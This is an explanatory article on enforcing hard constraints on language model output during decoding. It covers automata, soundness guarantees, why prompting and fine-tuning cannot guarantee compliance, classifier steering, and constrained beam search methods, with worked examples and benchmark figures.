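# Enforcing hard constraints on language model output during decoding, and what a guarantee requires

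## What is a hard constraint, and what would it mean to guarantee one?

Constrained decoding is a family of methods for making a language model's output meet a stated condition, such as containing a certain word, avoiding another, or following a data format closely enough for a program to read it. The methods leave the trained model unchanged and act during decoding, when software turns the model's probabilities into words. Developers use them to get function calls and database queries that other programs will accept, and to keep unwanted vocabulary out of a text. Companies that sell access to models also offer such methods, often with a "guarantee", which can mean several different things.

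### From a prefix to a finished text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given the tokens so far, known as the prefix, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The decoder picks one token and adds it to the prefix, and the model computes new probabilities.

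Models that write this way, each token depending on the ones before it, are autoregressive. The probability of a whole text y is the product of the steps:

a(y) = a(first token) × a(second token, given the first) × a(third token, given the first two) × …

Here *a* stands for the model, and every factor also depends on the user's prompt. Because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero, softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, including tokens the user has banned.

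Sampling, one of two broad ways to pick a token, draws one at random in proportion to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the words' probabilities. Most samplers adjust the probabilities before drawing. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" to 0.02. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings control how often the sampler picks less probable tokens, but they don't take a user's condition into account.

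The alternative is to search for a probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, which can produce a less probable text overall. Suppose "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, but the best continuation after "all" has probability 0.5 and the best one after "the" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "all" and ends with a probability of 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22, while starting with "the" would have given 0.33 × 0.9, or about 0.30. Beam search avoids this mistake by carrying several prefixes forward and dropping the least probable at each step. It still does not guarantee the most probable text, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods, because that text may begin with a prefix that was dropped early. Beam search does well at translation and badly at open-ended writing, and developers of chat systems have largely abandoned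 it, but the early methods for forcing words into a sentence build on it.

Generation ends with a complete text when the decoder picks a special end-of-text token from the vocabulary. Otherwise, it stops when the decoder reaches its token budget, the maximum number of tokens it may emit, even if the text is unfinished. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for programmers who use the company's models, lists the two outcomes under separate codes, with instructions to raise the limit or continue the response in the second case. A text cut off by the budget can easily fail a condition meant for finished texts.

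### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A hard constraint is a yes-or-no test b(y) on the finished text, equal to 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) says that a text generator p obeys b if p(y) > 0 implies b(y) = 1. A generator that produces a failing text even once in a billion runs does not meet this standard.

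A soft preference makes texts that meet a requirement more likely but leaves other texts possible. A hard constraint can easily become a soft preference without anyone noticing. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) starts with a hard constraint but, to make the search manageable, converts it into a penalty that lowers a candidate text's score by a fixed amount for each requirement it misses. This is a soft preference, because the method can still output a text without a required word if the search finds nothing that scores higher. On a test of writing sentences with required concepts, the method substantially raised coverage of those concepts across six fine-tuned models, from 82.2–95.0% under ordinary beam search to 97.3–98.7%.

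The same paper supplies a convenient notation, conjunctive normal form, or clause form for short. The smallest unit is "contains this phrase" or "does not contain this phrase". A clause joins such units with "or", and the constraint joins the clauses with "and". An example:

(snow or snowy) and (dog or dogs) and not cat

The alternatives in a clause cover the inflected forms of a word. The coverage figures come from CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model writes an everyday sentence using a few given concepts, and any grammatical form of each concept counts.

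With whole-word matching, "The dog ran through the snow." gives b = 1, because "snow" satisfies the first clause, "dog" satisfies the second, and the absence of "cat" satisfies the third. In "Two dogs chased a cat across a snowy field.", "snowy" satisfies the first clause and "dogs" the second, but "cat" violates the third, and a single violation makes b = 0.

When a text is unfinished, a decoder has to know whether the constraint can still be met, as well as whether it holds now. "The dog ran" does not satisfy the snow clause, but a later word can fix that, whereas no later word can fix "The dog chased a cat".

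### Finite automata

A decoder can keep track of this with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. The automaton reads a text token by token, moving between states as it goes, and accepts the text if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) includes a diagram of a small automaton for the constraint that the text must contain "gets cold".

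The machine has three states, A, B and C, and starts in A. The word "gets" moves it to B, and any other word leaves it in A. From B, the word "cold" moves it to C. A second "gets" keeps it in B, because "cold" may still come next, and any other word sends it back to A. C is the accepting state, and the machine stays there whatever word follows. The words of "it gets dark and gets cold" take the machine to A, B, A, A, B and C in turn, so it accepts. The words of "it gets very cold" take it to A, B, A and A, so it rejects.

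The automaton's only memory is its current state. Its definition lists the states, the tokens, the transition rule, the start state and the accepting states. If each token leads from a given state to exactly one next state, the automaton is deterministic. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses nondeterministic automata, in which a token may lead to several next states and the automaton accepts if any path ends in an accepting state.

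Standard constructions combine automata with "and", "or" and "not", so the dog-and-snow constraint also has an automaton. Five states are enough: neither word seen, only "snow" seen, only "dog" seen, both seen, and a dead state that "cat" leads to from every state and that nothing leads out of. Only "both seen" is an accepting state. Once a token leads to the dead state, the constraint can no longer be satisfied, so a decoder can mask such tokens by setting their probability to zero before it chooses the next one.

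An automaton has finite memory, so it cannot check that brackets match at every possible depth of nesting. That requires a grammar. Zhang and colleagues observe that real outputs have a maximum length, and that under such a maximum an automaton exists for any constraint. However, that automaton may be far too large to build.

### The target distribution

Many generators could obey a given constraint, and they would write very different texts. The usual standard of comparison is the model's own distribution, cut down to the texts that pass and rescaled:

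g(y) = a(y) × b(y) / Z, where Z is the total probability that the model gives to passing texts.

Kim and colleagues name this the gold model; target distribution is the plainer term. Imagine a model that can produce only four texts:

| Finished text | Model a(y) | Passes b(y) | Target g(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog slept. | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog chased a cat in the snow. | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog ran through the snow. | 0.08 | 1 | 0.80 |
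| Two dogs crossed a snowy field. | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 |

Z is 0.10 here. It is also the acceptance rate, the chance that one freely generated text passes.

The target is the natural ideal because, among all distributions that never break the constraint, it is the closest to the model. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a generator p from the model, which is the average of log(p(y)/a(y)) over texts drawn from p. For the target, this divergence is −log Z, about 2.3 in the table (with natural logarithms). The rarer the passing texts are under the model, the further even the target is from the model's unconstrained distribution.

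The cut does not change the relative odds of passing texts. The third sentence in the table was four times as likely as the fourth before the cut and is four times as likely after it. *AdapTrack* (2025), on a decoder for program code, aims to preserve the same ratios. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a sentence saying potatoes come from South America a hundred times the probability of one saying they come from Africa. If both sentences pass, the target keeps the factor of a hundred. They conclude that, among passing texts, the target does not distort what the model knows. They are right about the ratios, but preserving them does not make the passing texts good. When Z is tiny, the target depends on how the model ranks texts that it hardly ever produces, where its probabilities may be least reliable.

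The formula also describes a distribution without giving a way to sample from it. Kim and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that for some constraints no efficient token-by-token model can match that distribution exactly.

### Four things that "guaranteed" can mean

A decoder is sound if every output it returns satisfies the constraint. Most people take "guaranteed" to mean this, and it is surprisingly easy to achieve. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in one line that *ChopChop*, their system for constraining program code, is sound. The algorithm tests each finished text against the constraint before returning it, so the proof holds even if the system wrongly predicts which prefixes are still viable. But the algorithm is also allowed to return nothing, and a decoder that never returns anything is still sound.

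A decoder can guarantee that every text it returns is valid without guaranteeing that it will return one. Rejection sampling generates complete texts freely, discards the failures and returns the first that passes. This makes it sound and gives it exactly the target distribution, but the number of tries has no limit. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test files for the SQLite database and found that 2 of 500 samples fitted the required grammar. If 0.4% is the true rate, a user waits for 250 samples on average, and about one user in seven would still have nothing after 500. They therefore define a sampler as constraint-satisfying only if it delivers a valid sample within the time allowed. For some constraints, such as "dog and not dog", no valid text exists, so any decoder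 must return either nothing or something wrong.

Commercial promises tend to blur these two properties. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide to getting responses in a fixed data format, says that structured outputs "guarantee schema-compliant responses" and are "Always valid". AWS offers the same kind of feature but warns that a response that reaches the token limit comes back as incomplete JSON even with the feature on. Soundness fails if a program treats that fragment as an answer, but holds if the program checks the stop code first and discards the fragment, which leaves it without an output.

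A third property is closeness to the target distribution, which is a matter of degree. A decoder can return valid text every time and still favour sentences that the model would rarely produce compared with other valid ones. Nagy and colleagues define a weaker, related property called completeness, which requires only that every valid text has some chance of appearing.

The last property concerns the formula more than the decoder, because b has to express what the user meant. The dog-and-snow constraint was presumably meant to keep cats out of the scene. "Two dogs chased three cats through the snow." passes because the formula bans "cat" but not "cats". "Huskies ran through the snow." fails, although it describes dogs in a winter scene. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, find both kinds of error in tools that constrain program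 code. They distinguish three sets: the programs the model tends to write, the programs the user wants, and the programs the constraint allows. A proof about the decoder cannot correct a mismatch between the second set and the third.

The first two properties alone amount to little, since a program that ignores its input and always prints "Two dogs crossed a snowy field." has both. Every output satisfies the constraint, and the program always produces one immediately. But it prints that sentence with probability 1, compared with 0.20 under the target distribution in the table. The mismatch would be far worse with a real model, which could write countless valid texts. Someone who wanted a story about a sled race would get the same six words as someone who wanted a product description. Kim and colleagues cite this degenerate case to explain why a generator should stay near the original model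 as well as obey the constraint.

### Why 99% is a different kind of number

Good decoders without a guarantee often come close to full marks. In a comparison on CommonGen by Zhang and colleagues, a look-ahead version of beam search called A\*esque reached 98.8%. For a single sentence on a screen that may be plenty. A service that feeds its outputs to another program runs the decoder thousands of times, and small failure rates add up:

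| Satisfaction rate | Expected failures in 1,000 outputs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 − s^1000, where s is the satisfaction rate, which is correct if failures are independent. In practice, failures may cluster on certain difficult prompts, which lowers the chance that a batch contains any failure but raises the number of failures in the batches that do. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures per batch.

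The bottom row requires a true rate of 100%, which testing alone cannot establish. If a decoder passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. More trials lower that limit but never bring it to zero. Establishing a rate of 100% requires showing, from how the decoder works, that it cannot return a failing text, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

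## Why do prompting, training and learned steering fall short of a guarantee?

The simplest way to get a required word into a text is to ask the model for it. If that doesn't work often enough, a developer can train the model on good examples, lower the scores of unwanted tokens, or add a second model that steers the first. All of these can make the output satisfy the constraint more often, sometimes much more often, but none of them guarantees that it always will, because the model still has a small probability of generating a text that fails.

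### The argument from softmax

Kim and colleagues use the example of a ban on the token "bad" to explain the problem. Suppose a developer samples many texts from a model, deletes every text that contains "bad", and fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on the rest. The new model will use "bad" less often. But fine-tuning only changes the parameters that produce the model's scores. The scores stay finite, so softmax still gives "bad" a positive probability at every step.

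Any text the base model could produce therefore remains possible after fine-tuning, because every token in it keeps a positive probability. Kim and colleagues note that this limits PPO, which trains a model on rewards, and DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Prompting has the same limit, because an instruction changes the scores by adding tokens to the prefix but doesn't lower any score to minus infinity. These methods can't guarantee that a required word appears either, because the end-of-text token also has a positive probability at every step, so the text can always end before the word does appear.

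Failures can still be rare. Suppose that at each step the banned token has a single competitor, whose score is 10 higher. The banned token then has a probability of about 0.000045 per step, and about 4% of 1,000-token texts will contain it. With a gap of 20, only about one text in half a million will, and an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. The softmax argument rules out a proof that failures never happen, but their frequency has to be measured.

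Top-k and top-p sampling set some tokens' probabilities to zero, and they usually drop a banned token that ranks low. After some prefixes, though, the banned token may rank near the top, and then it can still be sampled.

### How well models comply when asked

Strong models rarely use words they are told to avoid. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with instructions to avoid given keywords 99.94% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 99.59%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 81%. The two best scores, both from 2025 models, correspond to 6 and 41 failures in 10,000.

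Models do much worse at exact counting. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models 100 short factual tasks, each with an instruction to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words in everything the model returned. With the plainest wording, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 82.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 62.7% with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words before replying. Both models came out in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

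The researchers then changed the wording and kept the tasks, the targets and the checking program the same:

| Instruction, with N as the target | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 80.7% | 63.7% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 67.0% | 62.3% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Use no word count except N. | 24.0% | 32.3% |

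When asked for the chemical symbol of gold in five words, GPT-5.5 answered "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." under the first wording and "Au" under the last. Compliance can also drop without negative phrasing. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7% with an affirmative sentence that put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"). Human annotators read nearly all of the wordings they saw as demanding the same exact count. A developer who measures 80% with one prompt therefore can't assume that a harmless-looking edit will preserve it.

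Compliance also depends heavily on how much variation the constraint allows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit an exact word count 58.3% of the time, used a given keyword exactly once 88.0% of the time, and always complied when any length from 8 to 12 words was allowed. It scored 0% on the same study's test of JSON, a common data format, which required the entire output to parse as JSON with the right keys and no extra prose. Nearly all the failures were outputs that did not parse. A score of exactly zero probably comes from a fixed habit, such as wrapping the data in Markdown, rather than an inability to write JSON, but a program that expects bare JSON would still reject every answer.

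Models find it harder to meet several requirements at once than to meet one. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, with reasoning switched on, on 5,000 instructions that each combined three formatting rules. Kimi K3 followed all three rules in 82.8% of its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 82.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60.1%. These scores probably understate ordinary performance, because the researchers had discarded the instructions that models found easiest. The scores also depend on two judge models, which disagreed on about one judgment in eight, and the researchers settled only a sample of those disagreements by hand. Adding a fixed reminder to the prompt to list the constraints, plan the answer and check it before replying raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 52.8% to 65.2%.

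If the three rules fail independently, Kimi K3's score implies that it follows each rule about 94% of the time. At that rate, fewer than 1% of its answers to a prompt with 80 rules would follow them all. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment with roughly this result. At 80 rules, almost no answers from any of the five models were free of violations. The paper also reviews a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

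GPT-4o, an older model, had the same gap between words and counts. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), it included required keywords 98% of the time but met a specific character count only 62% of the time. Training can close much of a gap like this for one kind of constraint. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports results from OpenAI's test of complex schemas, which specify the fields that a piece of JSON must have. An older GPT-4 scored below 40%, and a new model trained to understand such schemas scored 93%. OpenAI judged that still too unreliable for developers to build on, so it added a mask on invalid tokens, which raised the score to 100%.

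### Penalties and biases on scores

A developer with access to the token scores, also called logits, can change them directly. This is usually done with a logit bias, a fixed number that the decoder adds to a token's score before softmax. Subtracting a penalty β from a token's score divides its odds against all the other tokens by e^β.

In the earlier four-word example, the prefix "So long and thanks for" gave "all" a score of 1.2 and a probability of 44%. A penalty of 5 divides its odds by about 148 and cuts its probability to 0.5%. But if the prefix "All for one and one for" raised the score of "all" to 11.2 and the other three scores stayed the same, "all" would still have a probability of 99% after the penalty, because its score rose by 10 and the penalty subtracts only 5.

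A larger penalty is harder to overcome. A penalty of 100 divides the odds by about 10^43, which is a ban for practical purposes but strictly still a soft preference. Only an infinite penalty, which is the same as a mask, gives a probability of exactly zero at every prefix, because e to the power of minus infinity is zero.

A fixed bias of any size is poorly suited to enforcing required words. Suppose the user wants "snow" to appear once, somewhere it makes sense. A bias large enough to ensure that "snow" appears will also push it into the first position, and then into the next. The right adjustment depends on what the text already contains and what could still follow.

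### Steering with a learned classifier

Probability theory gives the right adjustment. By Bayes' rule, if the finished text is to pass, the probability of each next token should be proportional to

a(token, given the prefix) × P(the finished text passes, given the prefix and this token)

The language model supplies the first factor. The second is a sum over all possible continuations, which are far too many to list, so *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small neural classifier to estimate it. The training data are finished texts labeled pass or fail. Every prefix of each text becomes a training example with the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will pass, even if the prefix doesn't pass yet.

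At each decoding step, FUDGE takes the model's 200 most probable tokens and runs the classifier on the prefix extended by each one. It multiplies the two probabilities, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and draws a token. Suppose the constraint is again (snow or snowy) and (dog or dogs) and not cat, and the prefix is "The dog ran into the". With invented numbers and only three candidates:

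| Next token | Model's probability | True chance of passing | Exact result | Classifier's estimate | Learned result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| snow | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The classifier is nearly perfect in this example, and steering raises the probability of "snow" from 20% to 84%. But the classifier scores "cat" at 0.01 instead of zero, so the model still picks "cat" about four times in a thousand, and every continuation after "cat" fails. Steering can't repair the mistake afterwards. If the classifier gives all of those continuations the same low estimate, rescaling the probabilities cancels that estimate out, and the model continues as if there were no constraint.

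Multiplying a token's probability by 0.01 is the same as subtracting about 4.6 from its score, so FUDGE in effect applies a penalty that varies with the prefix. An estimate of exactly zero would make the penalty infinite, but a neural classifier normally can't produce one. It computes its estimate with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which is positive for every finite score x. Yang and Klein acknowledge that their method cannot fully guarantee the desired property. They attribute this to the approximate classifier and to the cut-off at 200 candidate tokens, which can remove a token that the constraint needs.

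Steering can still help, as Yang and Klein's hardest test of FUDGE shows. GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. It never succeeded unaided, but it succeeded 21% of the time with fine-tuning and 44% with FUDGE. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic check 45% of the time. Yang and Klein point out that a decoder with hard rules for metre and rhyme could score 100% on this task, but they wanted a method that also works for properties such as formality, where no program can rule out a next word based on half a sentence. A learned estimate may be the best available option for such properties.

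Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, improve the estimate with a method called NADO. They sample texts from the language model itself, label them with a program that checks the constraint, and train the second network on these labeled texts. The network learns how often this model satisfies the constraint when it continues a given prefix, whereas FUDGE may learn from texts from another source. They also train the network to be consistent, meaning that its estimate for a prefix should equal the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. With perfect estimates, the method would sample exactly from the target distribution.

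They prove a bound for imperfect estimates. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, the divergence between the target and the steered model stays below (2L + 2) × ln δ for a text of L tokens. If the estimates are also fully consistent, it stays below 2 × ln δ, however long the text. This bound does not establish soundness. When a prefix can no longer lead to a valid text, the true chance is zero. A positive estimate is not within any factor of zero, so the bound does not apply. Divergence is also a lenient measure of failure. A generator that breaks the constraint 11.2% of the time, but otherwise matches the target perfectly, has a divergence of only 0.12.

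That failure rate is NADO's on CommonGen, a benchmark of sentences that must include required concepts. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, Zhang and colleagues list satisfaction rates of 47.0% for FUDGE and 88.8% for NADO. The two figures are dated and come from different portions of the benchmark, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter much. An earlier paper, *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023), reports NADO's 88.8% alongside its coverage, the average share of required concepts that appear, which was 97.1%. Each sentence needs three to five concepts, and 0.971 to the fourth power is 0.889, so a method that misses one required concept in 34 gets about one sentence in nine wrong.

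NADO still steers strongly even when the base model has no information about the required words. In Meng and colleagues' test on such a version of GPT-2 Large, it raised coverage from 8.5% to 96.1%. The second network at most doubles the computing time per step, but it must be trained again for each new type of constraint. *DiNADO* (2023) corrects flaws in NADO's design but still relies on a trained network for guidance. Getting an exact zero when the constraint can no longer be met requires a different kind of second model, simple enough that a program can calculate the chance of success instead of estimating it.

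### When a soft method is enough

Many applications don't need constraints enforced during decoding. Prompting plus a check is a sensible design if compliance is already high, a program can check the result quickly, and the user can wait for another attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 meets exact word counts 82.3% of the time, so it would need 1.2 attempts on average, and five independent attempts would all fail about once in 5,800 tasks. This design is a form of rejection sampling, so the system as a whole is sound even though the model is not. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, adds the same kind of check to a model they have trained to pass more often.

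The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded on the JSON test under any of the three wordings, so retrying would not have helped. Retrying helps less, too, when failures cluster on a few difficult prompts. It also requires a reliable check. Counting words takes one line of code, but for properties such as tone a developer may have to rely on another language model as judge, whose scores can be too high. Kutomanov cites a comparison on prompts with ten instructions in which a judge model gave a score of 0.657 and a program gave 0.213.

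A chat service that displays each word as the model produces it can't retry, because the user sees a banned word before a check on the finished text can reject it. Published compliance rates also come from ordinary prompts, whereas a user who wants the banned word can keep trying prompts until the model produces it.

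## How does beam search work required words into a sentence, and why does it sometimes miss?

A decoder can exclude a word just by masking it, but including a word takes planning, because the sentence must reach a place where the word fits before it ends. Beam search can help because it extends several prefixes at once, so it can try the word early in one prefix and save it for later in another.

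Ordinary beam search does nothing to include required words, because it ranks prefixes by probability alone. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, explain why two simple repairs fail. If the decoder tests the constraint only on finished texts, none of them may pass, and a beam wide enough to include one that does may be too large to run. If it tests every prefix, and the required words are "dog" and "snow", it rejects "The" because neither word has appeared yet.

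### A beam for every automaton state

Constrained beam search keeps a separate beam for each state of the constraint's finite automaton. For example, the constraint (snow or snowy) and (dog or dogs) and not cat needs four beams, one for each state except the dead state that "cat" leads to. The prefix "The dog" goes into the beam for prefixes that have a dog word but no snow word yet. There it competes with "My dogs" but not with "The man", however probable "The man" is.

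At each step, the model scores every possible next token for every prefix in every beam. The automaton assigns each extended prefix to a state, and each beam keeps its k most probable members. The decoder takes its output only from the "both" beam. It stops when that beam holds a finished text more probable than every unfinished prefix. Adding tokens can never raise a text's probability, so no unfinished prefix could overtake it.

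Anderson and colleagues built the method to caption photographs. An image tagger suggested words, and the decoder forced up to four of them into the caption. This let the captioning model mention objects that were missing from its training captions, such as zebras. The quality of the captions depends on the tags, though. The method turned the tags "hold", "man", "couch" and "other" into "A man holding a couch with other people."

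Each clause that requires a word doubles the number of beams, because the automaton must track which subset of the clauses the text has satisfied, so C clauses need 2^C beams. Alternatives within a clause add no beams. Four clauses need 16 beams, which Anderson and colleagues found fast enough, and ten need 1,024.

### Grouping by how many words are done

*Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) reduces this computation by grouping prefixes by how many required tokens they contain, regardless of which ones. Ten required one-token words then need 11 groups. The decoder can extend a prefix in three ways: it can add a token from the model's predictions, start a required phrase, or continue one it has already started. The last two move the prefix up a group. Only finished texts in the top group, which contain every required token,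 can become the output.

They tested the method on translation, with a simulated user who supplied up to three missing words from a reference translation in each round. After three rounds, the English–German score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, rose from 18.4 to 43.9. Part of that gain comes from giving the decoder words from the reference. To check that the decoder was putting words where they belonged, they therefore ran a separate test with technical terms, comparing the method with inserting the terms at random places.

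Dynamic beam allocation reduces computation further by keeping one beam of fixed size and dividing its slots among the groups (Post and Vilar, 2018, *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*). If a group has too few prefixes to fill its slots, neighbouring groups use the spare ones. To keep the search progressing, the decoder always considers every missing required word as the next token, however improbable it is. It also forbids the end-of-text token until the prefix contains all of the required words.

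In the table below, N is the length of the text, k the beam size and C the number of required words:

| Method | How it groups prefixes | Running time | Prefixes per step, for k = 10 and C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search | By which words they contain | N × k × 2^C | 10,240 |
| Grid beam search | By how many words they contain | N × k × C | 110 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | By how many, within one shared beam | N × k | 10 |

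Post and Vilar's decoder took about 0.6 seconds per sentence, roughly three times as long as unconstrained decoding, regardless of the number of required words. With a beam of only five, it still included all the words, but the translations got worse. Requiring a word that doesn't suit the sentence also makes the translation worse, at any beam size. When they forced "weak" into a translation about a high-ranking member from Berlin, the result was "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin."

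Grouping by number also makes prefixes with different required words compete with each other. "The dog" and "The snow" each contain one required word, so they share a group. If "dog" is the more common word, prefixes with "dog" fill the group and the search postpones "snow", even when the best sentence would start with it. A hard word can then be added late to a sentence that has no good place for it. Given "dog", "scrub", "soap" and "water", grid beam search wrote "Soap and water scrubbed dog with a towel."

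Papay and Klinger (2026) measured this bias in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*. They had a small model, TinyLlama, write 1,000 one-sentence stories, each required to include five random words that the prompt didn't mention. Under grid beam search, rarer words tended to come later in the sentence. The correlation was weak (−0.10) but very unlikely to be due to chance. Keeping one beam per automaton state produced no significant correlation, and the resulting sentences were on average about 11 times as probable under the model. This method took 47 seconds per sentence, compared with 21 for grid beam search, a much smaller difference than you would expect from tracking 32 groups instead of six.

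The proposed remedy, fair grid beam search, subtracts from each prefix's log-probability an estimate of how hard its missing words will be to add, based on how often the model uses those words. This removed the measurable bias in the story test and took almost no extra time, but it recovered only a small part of the lost probability. On CommonGen, it weakened the correlation from −0.28 to −0.06.

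### NeuroLogic Decoding

Lu and colleagues wanted the speed of a single beam without the bias towards easy words, and they wanted to support "or" and "not" as well as "and". NeuroLogic Decoding accepts any constraint in clause form. For every prefix, it records which of four states each clause is in:

| Clause state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibly unsatisfied | A later word can still satisfy it | (dog or dogs) after "The" |
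| Irreversibly unsatisfied | No later word can satisfy it | (not cat) after "The cat" |
| Reversibly satisfied | It holds now, but a later word can break it | (not cat) after "The dog" |
| Irreversibly satisfied | No later word can break it | (dog or dogs) after "The dog" |

A clause that mixes the two kinds of condition can change state more than once. The clause (not "cat") or "kitten" starts out reversibly satisfied. If "cat" appears, the clause becomes reversibly unsatisfied, and if "kitten" follows, it becomes irreversibly satisfied.

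To update these states quickly, the decoder keeps two prefix tries, which are trees where phrases with the same beginning share a branch. This lets the decoder follow a partly written phrase one token at a time. One trie holds the required phrases that could still satisfy a clause, and the other holds the banned phrases whose absence currently satisfies one. In the running example, the first trie starts with "snow", "snowy", "dog" and "dogs", and the second starts with "cat". When "dog" appears, its clause is permanently satisfied, so the decoder deletes "dog" and "dogs" from the first trie.

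With k prefixes in the beam, every token in the vocabulary is a possible extension of every prefix. NeuroLogic reduces these candidates to k new prefixes in three steps:

1. Pruning removes every candidate with an irreversibly unsatisfied clause. Of the rest, it keeps only those that are among the α most probable and also have one of the β highest numbers of satisfied clauses.
2. Grouping puts candidates together if they have irreversibly satisfied the same set of clauses. "The dog" and "The snow" therefore go into different groups.
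3. Selecting ranks the candidates within each group by a score, then takes the best from each group in rotation until the beam is full.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding*, a follow-up paper, write the score as

score = log a(prefix) + λ × (largest matched share of a required phrase)

The second term rewards a prefix for being partway through a phrase. If the text must contain "apple tree" and the prefix ends in "apple", half the phrase is matched, so with λ = 0.1 the reward is 0.05.

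Here is the running example with k = 2, α = 5, β = 2 and invented probabilities. Each required phrase is one token long, so the reward is zero and the score depends only on the prefix's probability. The search starts from "The", and the table leaves out improbable candidates.

| Step | Candidates and their probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cat 0.35; The dog 0.30; The man 0.20; The snow 0.05 | The dog; The man |
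| 2 | The dog loved 0.09; The dog barked 0.06; The man walked 0.04; The man smiled 0.02 | The dog loved; The man walked |
| 3 | The dog loved the 0.036; The man walked his 0.020; The dog loved his 0.018; The man walked to 0.012; The dog loved snow 0.009 | The dog loved the; The dog loved snow |
| 4 | The dog loved the park 0.011; The dog loved snow. 0.005 | both |

In step 1, pruning removes "The cat", the most probable candidate, because no later word can undo its violation. The other three candidates belong to three different groups, but there are only two slots, so "The snow" is dropped. In step 2, "The dog barked" is more probable than "The man walked", but rotation gives the second slot to the group without "dog".

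In step 3, "The dog loved snow" satisfies all three clauses. The other two prefixes with a dog satisfy two, and the two about the man satisfy only the ban on "cat". Since β = 2, pruning keeps only prefixes with the two highest counts, which removes both prefixes about the man. The remaining candidates form two groups, one with only "dog" and one with both required words, and the search keeps one prefix from each.

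At the end, NeuroLogic keeps only the hypotheses that satisfy the most clauses and returns the one with the highest score. "The dog loved snow." satisfies three clauses, so NeuroLogic returns it even though the sentence about the park is about twice as probable.

### How often it works

On CommonGen, NeuroLogic improved both coverage of the required concepts and similarity to human-written sentences. For three models trained on the task, Lu and colleagues report:

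| Model | Coverage, beam search | Coverage, NeuroLogic | BLEU-4, beam search | BLEU-4, NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 82.2% | 97.7% | 24.7 | 26.7 |
| T5-Large | 89.7% | 98.5% | 26.9 | 28.1 |
| BART | 95.0% | 98.7% | 29.1 | 30.6 |

With the same GPT-2, grid beam search and dynamic beam allocation reached almost the same coverage as NeuroLogic (97.2% and 97.4%), but their BLEU-4 scores were only 16.8 and 18.6, well below that of ordinary beam search. NeuroLogic's main advantage over them was therefore sentence quality.

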